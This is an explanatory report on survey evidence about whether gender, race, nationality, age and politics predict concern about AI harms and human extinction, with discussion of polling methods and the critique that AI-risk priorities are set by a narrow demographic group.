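# Whether gender, race and nationality predict views on AI risk

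## The claim about a narrow group, and how polls can test it

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which ones deserve the most attention. Some researchers work on harms that AI systems already cause, such as police accusing the wrong person because of a faulty face match. Others work on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, up to human extinction. Both belong to AI safety in the broad sense of keeping AI systems from causing harm.

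Critics have long complained that the field's priorities on AI risk are skewed because the people who set them are mostly men, mostly white, and mostly from Silicon Valley or places like it. This report calls that complaint the distortion claim. Much of the dispute is about values, but polls can test part of it. If gender, race and nationality shape which AI dangers people take seriously, answers should differ between women and men, between racial groups, and between nationalities.

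### The critics' case and the reply to it

*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) argued that fears about the future effects of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Other critics connect that complaint to the identity of the people who hold those fears. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru did so in a public discussion, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, when she described the founding of OpenAI as "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people". She also said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told CNN that her worries about language models were minuscule compared with his own. She said this is how such people "get to dismiss our present-day concerns".

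The philosopher Émile Torres, who took part in the same discussion, once belonged to the longtermist movement, which holds that the far future matters most morally. Torres gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars "who weren't white men", weaknesses in longtermism's philosophical arguments, and the violent history of utopian movements. In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, Gebru and Torres traced the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argued that racism and sexism remain widespread in that drive, and that the language of "safety" helps its proponents evade accountability.

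In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) explain how the makeup of existential risk studies, the field that studies threats to humanity's survival, could skew its conclusions. They call the field "unrepresentative of humanity at large" in gender, ethnicity, nationality, income, class, age, religion and profession. Nobody has data on human extinction, so researchers have to imagine how it might happen. According to Cremer and Kemp, this allows personal preferences and biases to influence their work, and the field often ranks AI above climate change even though it has far more evidence about climate change.

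Some critics focus more on who funds the field than on demography. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. If they are right, the field's priorities could stay the same even if it recruited equally from both sexes and every continent, because the same people would still fund the work.

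Defenders of work on catastrophic risk reply that a group's makeup is weak evidence about whether it is right. Majorities have been badly wrong before, for example about slavery and women's rights, and the reformers who opposed them were small, untypical minorities. Some also point to climate science, where they see a similar surplus of highly educated Western men. Others note that people who care unusually strongly about extinction will fill the small field that studies it, while other outlooks dominate the many fields that do not. Critics answer that the comparison with reformers fails when a minority view suits the wealthy people who fund it.

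The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Cremer and Kemp concede that representativeness does not show whether a view is right or wrong. They worry about relying on a single outlook under deep uncertainty, and they cite theoretical work in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a group whose members are individually better but similar. Existential risk researchers acknowledged in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which they drew up after a workshop in May 2023, that their field did not yet have the diversity of methods and perspectives it needs.

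The distortion claim breaks down into four premises:

1. A demographically narrow group sets the priorities for work on AI risk.
2. Gender, race or nationality predicts which AI risks a person takes seriously.
3. A more representative group would therefore rank the risks differently.
4. The present ranking is therefore mistaken.

Public polls can directly test whether gender, race or nationality predicts views on AI risk, but they give only indirect evidence of how a more representative group would rank the dangers. Poll respondents may have thought about AI only briefly, whereas members of a safety team or a citizens' assembly would study the subject first. Women who choose careers in AI may also differ from women in general. To find out who sets the priorities, researchers have to count the people in the field. Polls also cannot show that the present ranking is mistaken, because that depends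 on how dangerous AI is rather than on what people believe about it.

### Who works in AI and AI safety

Men are a large majority in AI, though estimates vary with the method of counting. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) puts women at around 22% of the field, citing a 2024 figure from the think tank Interface. In *Voices of Her* (2023), Ding, Liu and colleagues counted AI scholars with at least 100 citations and found that 18% were women. The share was 27% in language processing and 13% in robotics. They inferred gender from first names, which let them classify only about half of their 78,000 scholars and left out many people with East Asian or Indian names. Women made up 31% of the practitioners who answered the survey in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), but 10% of the researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

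Specialists in AI risk look somewhat less skewed by gender. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The 272 experts came from 37 countries; 68% were men, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The team had tried to recruit a diverse panel, so the field as a whole may be less diverse. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mostly through one international conference. Of these, 47% were in North America and 44% in Europe.

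None of these figures measures race, and continent is a poor substitute. A researcher who grew up in India and works in California counts as North American. The evidence therefore supports "mostly men" and "mostly in the West" well, but doesn't settle whether the group is "mostly white".

Influence over the field's priorities is probably more concentrated than the headcounts suggest. Cremer and Kemp observe that most existential risk research is done in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the money comes from millionaires and billionaires. Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) reports that women remain underrepresented in AI leadership, and that US news stories about AI cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women. The premise about a narrow group is therefore the easiest of the four to accept, at least for gender and region.

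### Four things pollsters ask about

Questions about AI risk measure different things, so a difference between groups on one question may not appear on another. General concern is unease about AI's overall effects. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, measures it by asking whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. Someone can be concerned about job losses or fake videos without ever thinking about extinction. Extinction concern is the narrower worry that AI could end the human race, or the belief that this is likely.

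Some pollsters ask for a numerical probability instead, but the answer depends heavily on the outcome and deadline in the question. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, assuming no new safeguards. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues contrast these estimates with an earlier forecasting tournament, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

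The distortion claim is about how people rank harms, so the most relevant questions make them choose among harms. A group that worries more about every harm may still rank them the same way. Ratings and choices can also differ within one panel. Overreliance on AI came 20th of the 24 risks when the experts rated severity, but 8th when they picked their top three concerns. This may be partly because they rated only risks they knew well but could pick from the whole list. They most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and the centralisation of power (24%). Gebru and Torres also warn about centralised power, so this mostly male and Western panel does not fit a simple picture of a field preoccupied with extinction.

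### Samples, weights and adjusted differences

Pollsters publish crosstabs, which are tables that split a poll's answers by group, such as men and women. A gap is the difference between two groups' answers, in percentage points. How far to trust a gap depends partly on how the pollster found the respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population. Members of an opt-in panel volunteer, often for a small payment, and may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody has measured. For instance, people who regularly take surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than other people. Volunteers can differ greatly from the population they are meant to represent. Women made up 61% of the respondents in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, nearly three times their estimated share of the field.

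Pollsters correct for known imbalances by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. For *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US organisation that polls voters about AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels in June 2026. It weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. The 55 Hispanic respondents made up about 5% of the sample but 11% after weighting, so on average each counted about twice. The share of the 185 Black respondents fell from 18% to 11%. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, used US population benchmarks to weight nearly 13,000 participants, who were relatively well educated and on average 38 years old. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster weights on, or traits closely tied to them, so it doesn't remove a bias such as an unmeasured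 enthusiasm for technology.

Crosstabs show raw gaps, and a raw gap between women and men may reflect another trait, such as party. In AIPI's sample, 43% of women and 27% of men called themselves Democrats. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of everyone else worried about AI, and gender made no difference within either group, the share of women who worried would still be about 3 points higher than the share of men. An adjusted difference is the gap that remains once an analyst holds age, education, party and other traits constant, and in this example it would be zero. A racial gap could likewise be partly an age gap, because white people made up 90% of AIPI's respondents aged 65 and over but 49% of those aged 18 to 34.

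The adjusted difference is the better guide to whether gender itself shapes opinion. But if the field took in a cross-section of women, the raw gap would better predict how the group's views would shift, because the women's politics and ages would also affect those views.

### Chance, and how much a real gap predicts

Even a perfectly random sample produces some gaps by luck. The margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample could move a result, usually at 95% confidence. For a gap between two groups, the formula is:

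1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n₁ + p(1−p)/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and p is the share who give a certain answer. Each term under the root is the variance of one group's result, which measures how much that result would vary from sample to sample. The variances add because chance affects each group separately. The multiplier 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters often use that value to be cautious.

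AIPI interviewed 474 men and 533 women, so the margin of error for the difference between them is 6.2 points, and a smaller gap could be chance. For the 55 Hispanic respondents against the 702 white ones, the margin is 13.7 points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected. Weighting widens both margins. For the whole sample, the formula without weighting gives 3.1 points, while AIPI reports 4.2, about a third more. If the margins for group comparisons widened in proportion, they would be roughly 8 and 19 points. Even these figures cover only random sampling error, and AIPI's panels were not random samples of the whole electorate.

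Long sets of crosstabs can also show differences that are due to chance. AIPI's run to 82 pages and split answers by gender, party, race, education, past vote and age. Even when the groups being compared don't truly differ, about one comparison in twenty will show a gap larger than a correctly calculated 95% margin of error. A gap that appears in several polls is therefore more trustworthy than a striking gap in a single table.

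A gap can also be real and predict very little. Suppose that 55% of women and 45% of men are concerned about AI. A large poll would clearly establish that 10-point gap. Yet someone who guessed that every woman was concerned and no man was would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The effect on a whole field is smaller still. If a field is 22% women, and its women and men are concerned at those same rates, about 47% of its members would be concerned. Raising the share of women to half would bring that to 50%. A 3-point shift could change the order of two nearly tied risks, but it would leave most rankings as they were.

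## General concern about AI by gender, race and country

Americans have become warier of AI since 2021, and most of the increase came by 2023. In 2021, 37% of US adults told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts the share at 52% in 2023, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. In the latest poll, only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew recruits its panel from randomly selected home addresses, but most of the people it approaches refuse or later drop out, and its cumulative response rate is about 3%.

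### Women and men in the United States

Pew Research Center's surveys have consistently found women more negative about AI than men. In November 2021, 13% of women and 22% of men were more excited than concerned. The gap remained when analysts accounted for party, education and race, according to Pew's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* (2022). The gap was much wider on driverless cars, which 37% of men but only 17% of women thought were a good idea for society. Women were also more likely than men to be at least somewhat concerned about AI that diagnoses medical problems (43% vs. 27%).

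Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reported that concern outweighed excitement in every major demographic group in August 2023, though men viewed specific uses more favorably than women did. The best figures for the trend question come from June 2025, when 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). The margin of error for that gap is about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. McClain and Park split the June 2026 answers by age but not by gender.

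In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults a different question: what effect will AI have over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*)? Among women, 43% expected a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, compared with 36% and 22% of men. Asked about the effect on themselves, 33% of women expected a negative one and 17% a positive one, while men were almost evenly split (27% negative, 29% positive).

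On both questions, the gap between men and women was larger for positive answers (11 points for society and 12 for the respondents themselves) than for negative answers (7 and 6 points). Some of the women who didn't share men's optimism were unsure rather than pessimistic. Most men and women thought that AI was advancing too quickly, but women were more likely to think so (68% against 58%).

### Racial and ethnic groups

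White adults were the most negative group in the February 2026 survey, and Asian adults were by far the most hopeful. The table combines the results from *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) with each group's size and margin of error.

| Group | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | Society: negative | Society: positive | Personally: negative | Personally: positive |
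|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,117 | 1.9 | 43% | 15% | 33% | 21% |
| Black | 505 | 4.9 | 35% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| Hispanic | 683 | 4.4 | 36% | 18% | 26% | 23% |
| Asian | 554 | 5.6 | 24% | 30% | 20% | 41% |

Pew interviewed extra Asian adults to get a usable sample, then weighted their answers to match their share of the population. It interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its Asian figures describe English speakers. That probably leaves out many older people and recent immigrants, whose views could differ. Asian adults were still more optimistic after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. They are also much more likely to use chatbots (70%) than white adults (46%) or Black and Hispanic adults (49%).

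White adults were 8 points more likely than Black adults to expect AI to have a negative effect on society, which is larger than the margin of error of about 5 points for that difference. But 18% of Black adults were unsure, compared with 12% of white adults, and the difference shrinks to about 6 points among people who gave a definite answer. Black adults were no more likely than white adults to expect a positive effect.

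Racial gaps also depend heavily on the question. In June 2025, 52% of white, 51% of Black, 47% of Hispanic and 47% of Asian adults were more concerned than excited about AI, differences that could be due to chance. In February 2026, a majority of each of these groups thought AI was advancing too quickly.

### How these gaps compare with age and party

The next table sets the gaps side by side. A positive number means that the group named first was more worried.

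| Gap (points) | More concerned than excited, June 2025 | Negative for society, February 2026 | Negative personally, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| White minus Black | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| White minus Hispanic | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| White minus Asian | 5 | 19 | 13 |
| Under 30 minus 65 and over | −9 | 13 | 9 |
| Democrats minus Republicans | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The gender gap is moderate, but it is the most consistent of the larger gaps. The age gap, by contrast, changes direction. Older people were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in June 2025, but adults under 30 were the most likely to predict harm in February 2026. This is partly because 21% of people aged 65 and over were unsure about AI's effect on society, compared with 8% of the youngest group.

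The age and party gaps have also changed quickly. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, the two parties were level (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The gap between the oldest and youngest adults fell from 19 points in 2023 to 4 in June 2026, because young people's concern kept rising. A field that recruited based on today's demographic gaps in views on AI could therefore find them out of date within a few years.

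### Differences between countries

Concern about AI varies more by nationality than by gender. Pew asked adults in 25 countries its trend question for *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Across these countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). It was lowest in South Korea (16%), India (19%), Israel (21%), Nigeria (24%) and Turkey (26%).

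The 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea is more than three times the American gender gap. Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in many of the countries, but not all. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. In some countries, age groups differed far more than men and women did. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35.

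Concern was low in South Korea and India for different reasons. Most South Koreans (61%) felt equally concerned and excited. In India, about a quarter of respondents gave none of the three answers. Excluding them raises the share of Indians who were more concerned than excited from 19% to about 26%, still half the American figure. Pew also interviewed Indians face to face, South Koreans by phone, and most Americans online, and people may answer differently when speaking to an interviewer. That can't explain the whole spread, because Pew also interviewed Italians by phone, and they were as concerned as Americans.

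Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the differences between countries either, although within many countries people who know more about AI are more likely to be excited about it. In Japan 53% had heard a lot about AI and 28% were mainly concerned, while in Brazil 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned. Trust in government may play some part. In India 89% trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece. But Australians were among the most worried, even though 65% of them trusted their country to regulate it.

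The polling company Ipsos finds a similarly wide spread between countries in its annual AI Monitor, which asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so the same person can report both. In the 2026 edition, an average of 50% across 32 countries said that products and services using AI made them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% were nervous in Britain and 29% were excited. In Japan 31% were nervous and 47% excited, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). Pew also found the Japanese less worried than the British, but by 11 points, compared with 31 in the Ipsos survey. The 2025 average was 52% across 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but the list of countries changes from year to year, so the 2-point fall may not reflect a change in opinion.

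Concern varied widely among Western countries, which complicates the idea of a "Western" view of AI. It was 50% in Italy, 45% in Canada, 31% in Sweden and 29% in Germany. The American public is among the most worried in the world, and Americans are heavily represented in AI safety. If the field recruited from all countries in proportion to population, and its members thought like their compatriots, its general concern would probably fall.

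### Why women are more worried

Pew's figures leave only a small role for a common explanation of the gender gap, that women know less about AI and use it less. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (2025) found that women reported more anxiety about AI and less knowledge and use of it. In February 2026, 55% of men and 41% of women told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. But 39% of people who had heard a lot expected AI to harm society, against 41% of those who had heard a little. Multiplying the 14-point difference in awareness by the 2-point difference in opinion gives about 0.3 points of the 7-point gender gap.

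How often people use AI explains more of the gender gap, but still only a small part of it. In June 2025, 62% of people who interacted with AI less than several times a week were mainly concerned, compared with 42% of those who interacted with it at least several times a day. Women were more likely than men to be infrequent users (42% against 33%). If concern depended only on frequency of use, these differences would produce a gender gap of about 2 points rather than 10. Wary people may also avoid AI, so low use could be a result of concern rather than its cause.

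Women remained more negative than men about AI's future even as the gender gap in chatbot use narrowed. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, which Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) treats as equal, although men were still more likely to use chatbots daily.

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues propose a different explanation in *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (2026): women dislike risk more than men on average, and AI exposes them to more risk at work. In November 2023, they surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada through an opt-in YouGov panel. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits (The Brighter Side of News, *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*).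 Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, a difference of about 5% of the scale (NDTV, *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*). Both averages are just below the midpoint.

The researchers measured attitudes to risk with questions about lotteries. They also ran an experiment that varied the probability that a company's adoption of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As the odds worsened, women's support fell more steeply than men's. Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, says that women were more sceptical of AI at work only when its economic outcome was uncertain. The experiment is good evidence that women respond more strongly to the odds of job losses, but weaker evidence about harms unrelated to work, such as surveillance or war.

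The job-loss explanation fits less well with another survey, *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), which compared 1,151 men and women. Men scored slightly higher on anxiety about losing their jobs to AI (2.95 against 2.83). Women scored higher on a measure called technoparanoia and slightly higher on fear of a machine revolt. Being anxious about one's own job is different from judging that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, so both findings could be right. But the result is a reason not to assume that women worry more about every AI harm.

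For *What concerns people about AI?*, a report for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns, including deepfakes, scams, job losses and superintelligence. He then used regression to estimate how gender and other traits each related to concern while holding the rest constant. The other traits included age, education, income, politics, religion and knowledge of AI, but not race. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted noticeably more concern. All the traits together explained just 8% of the variation in concern between people.

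People who worried more about one of the 16 concerns, such as scams, also tended to worry more about others, such as job losses and autonomous weapons. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in answers. For most of the 16 concerns, Travis M. found no notable correlation with any demographic trait. If women's extra worry is spread similarly across all the concerns, a field with more women might keep much the same priorities, but a sample of 403 volunteers is too small to settle that.

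### The white male effect

Older research on risk offers an explanation that covers both race and gender. For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz had about 1,500 Americans rate 25 hazards. White men consistently rated the risks lower than white women and people of other races did. This difference, which researchers call the white male effect, came mainly from about 30% of white men, who rated the risks very low. The other white men answered much like everyone else. The low raters were more educated, had higher incomes, were more conservative, and trusted institutions and authorities more.

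Flynn and his colleagues suggested that white men see less danger in technology because they build and manage so much of it and gain so much from it. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found the pattern again in a national telephone survey, reported in *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk* (2000). White men in their sample were more sympathetic to hierarchy and individualism than other respondents, and had more trust in the people who manage technology.

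Later researchers doubted that race and sex were the real causes. Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), traced the effect to white men with strongly hierarchical or individualist values, who play down dangers when taking them seriously would threaten their standing. Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid, in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception* (2011), found no difference in risk perception between men and women in Sweden, a relatively equal country. People with a foreign background perceived more risk there than native Swedes, so Olofsson and Rashid proposed that inequality produces the effect.

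If the effect applied to AI, a mostly white and male field would tend to underrate its dangers. In the polls, men were less worried than women, but white adults were at least as worried as other groups in June 2025 and clearly more negative in February 2026. Pew doesn't publish separate figures for white men, but they probably weren't the least negative group. For white men to fall below the 35% of Black adults who expected harm to society, more than 51% of white women would have to expect it, a gap of at least 16 points. White people make up about 60% of US adults and the national gender gap was only 7 points, so among everyone else, women would have to be about 6 points less negative than men.

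Political differences don't match the older pattern either. The men who dismissed hazards in the 1994 study were more often conservative than other people, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that conservatives saw more risk than liberals in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI. In the 2021 study, men still saw less risk than women after the researchers controlled for conservatism and demographic traits.

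Flynn's idea about control also fits poorly with survey answers from the general public. In June 2025, 63% of white adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, compared with 47% of Hispanic, 45% of Black and 40% of Asian adults. The share was 57% among both men and women. AI developers may feel far more in control than the average white American, so the idea could still hold for them.

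The white male effect would explain only half of what the critics describe. A tendency to play down hazards might lead white men to dismiss the present-day harms that Gebru and others emphasise, but it would not lead them to exaggerate the risk of extinction.

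## Fear of human extinction by gender, race and country

American women are warier of AI than American men, but they don't seem to be more afraid that it will end the human race. Black and white Americans also give similar answers about extinction. Answers have differed much more by age and, since 2023, by political ideology.

### The American trend since 2023

Americans' fear of extinction from AI didn't rise steadily as AI improved. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked them how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov found 43% that November. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). Chance could account for the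 3-point fall during 2023, but not for the 10-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024.

Several pollsters asked about AI risk again in September 2026, after a series of public warnings about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. These questions differ too much from YouGov's to show how much concern had risen since 2025.

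### Men and women, and racial groups

YouGov's articles on its extinction question mostly compare age groups, liberals with conservatives, and people who use AI often with people who don't. One commentator who looked through the April 2023 breakdowns saw no meaningful gender gap and somewhat more concern among Black respondents, but didn't test whether either result could be due to chance. With more than 20,000 respondents, the margin of error for a gender gap would be about 2 points, so a sizeable gap should have been visible.

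In a differently worded poll in August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list; 16% of men and 17% of women chose robots or AI. The table compares these answers with answers about loss of control and about AI in general, from three polls.

| Poll and question | Men | Women | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
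| **YouGov, August 2025** (respondents) | 488 | 640 | 721 | 145 | 178 |
| AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | 17% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| Negative feelings about AI | 35% | 43% | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| **AIPI, June 2026** (respondents) | 474 | 533 | 702 | 185 | 55 |
| Serious risk of losing control, and Congress should act | 84% | 83% | 85% | 79% | 85% |
| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | 47% | 65% | 62% | 36% | 37% |
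| **Rasmussen, April–May 2025** (respondents) | 512 | 555 | 736 | 128 | 139 |
| Somewhat or very concerned about AI | 69% | 75% | 73% | 70% | 63% |

The YouGov respondents showed the usual gender gap on general questions about AI, but not on extinction. Women were 8 points more likely than men to feel negative about AI, and only 16% of women felt positive about it, compared with 34% of men. Fear of extinction was only 1 point more common among women. After weighting, the margin of error for that difference is about 6 points, so the fear could be anywhere from 5 points more common among men to 7 points more common among women, which rules out a large gap in either direction.

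AIPI found the same contrast a year later. Women were 18 points more likely than men to be concerned about AI, yet men and women were equally likely to agree that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful systems. Similarly, 83% of men and 82% of women agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is weaker evidence than YouGov's. Losing control of AI need not mean extinction, and the statement about that risk also called on Congress to act, so some people may have agreed only with that part. There is also little room for a gap when more than 80% of both men and women agree.

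Racial gaps follow a similar pattern. White respondents were far more likely than Black respondents to feel negative about AI in the YouGov poll and to be concerned about it in AIPI's, but the two groups were within a point of each other on extinction. The 6-point gap between them on losing control could be chance, as could the 4-point gap between white and Hispanic respondents on extinction. In the poll described in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked only about concern in general.

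Men's greater familiarity with AI may raise their concern about extinction, but probably by too little to explain why women's extra wariness does not extend to that risk. MarketingProfs reported that at the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone. In August 2025, 20% of men and 13% of women told YouGov that they understood a great deal about what AI is. If knowledge were the only thing that mattered, that difference would make men about 1 point more concerned than women, which is too little to cancel a gap of the size found on general questions. A more likely explanation is that answers to the general questions reflect something else, such as how much people expect to gain from AI.

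### Age, ideology and work in technology

Age made a large difference in 2023. In a follow-up poll that April, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But almost the same shares (62% and 29%) were concerned about human extinction from any cause. Much of the age gap may therefore come from young people's general worry about humanity's future, although the two age groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons. The August 2025 poll had a smaller gap in the same direction: 21% of the youngest group and 11% of the oldest put AI among the likeliest causes of extinction. In AIPI's poll, by contrast, older voters were more likely than those under 35 to agree that losing control was a serious risk (89% against 77%).

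The ideological gap is new and comes almost entirely from rising concern among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. That month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks in general very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

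As recently as October 2025, politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI in the small Clearer Thinking study, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Liberals, who seem to worry slightly more about discrimination by AI, are now also more worried about extinction, which fits poorly with the argument that fear of extinction draws attention away from such harms.

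If a field recruits from the American public, its political balance would now affect its members' concern about extinction more than its gender balance would. The gap between liberals and conservatives grew from 3 points to 17 in three years and changed direction, so it is unlikely to reflect a fixed difference in how the two groups judge danger.

People who have worked in technology also differ little from Americans overall. In another survey, YouGov asked about the risk of "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all Americans. These technology workers presumably include many who never worked on AI or lived near Silicon Valley, so the result is weak evidence about the leaders the critics have in mind.

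### How wording changes the answers

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Less than four months later, Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. The September warnings may have raised concern, but people can also be somewhat concerned about a possible threat without thinking extinction is likely.

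YouGov's own polls show a similar spread. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, the radio station WIOD (2023) reported. In YouGov's April and November polls that year, fewer than half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because the answers depend on both how likely people think an event is and how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it.

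The time frame in a question also affects the answers. In April 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% said it was likely to end within a thousand. YouGov's question about concern over AI has no time frame. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults the same month, asked separately about extinction risk within 10 and 50 years.

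YouGov designed its April 2023 follow-up partly to test whether its first poll had exaggerated concern. In the first poll, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development before asking about extinction, and the pause question quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the follow-up, YouGov moved that question to the end, listed AI with eight other threats, and let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race. One in ten chose that answer, but 46% were concerned, the same share as in the first poll.

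The follow-up exposed a different problem, which was that people's answers were inconsistent. Near the start, before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone concerned about one cause ending the human race should be at least as concerned about it ending from any cause. The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is too large to be chance, though the 3-point gap for AI could be. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, and more of them then report concern.

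Polls that name AI therefore probably overstate how many people worry about extinction without prompting. The gap between two groups may still be accurate, because the prompt may raise both groups' answers equally. Limiting how many causes people can pick is more likely to distort the gap. In an August 2025 poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans put AI among the most likely causes of extinction. That difference could be due to chance, but Democrats also had less room for AI among their three choices, because 56% of them picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

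Some wording changes make little visible difference. YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original warning and 60% with arguments from both sides. Each version went to about 330 people, so an effect of several points could have gone unnoticed.

### Comparisons with other countries

These problems are worse when the polls come from different countries. In September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". That measures whether people find extinction plausible, so the answers can't be compared directly with any of the American figures. Someone could call extinction realistic but think it unlikely, and so answer no to The Argument's question, or call it unrealistic and still be somewhat concerned.

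That month's warnings also reached both countries, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. A fair comparison would need the same question asked in both countries at about the same time, because concern measured before and after such a week could differ for reasons unrelated to nationality.

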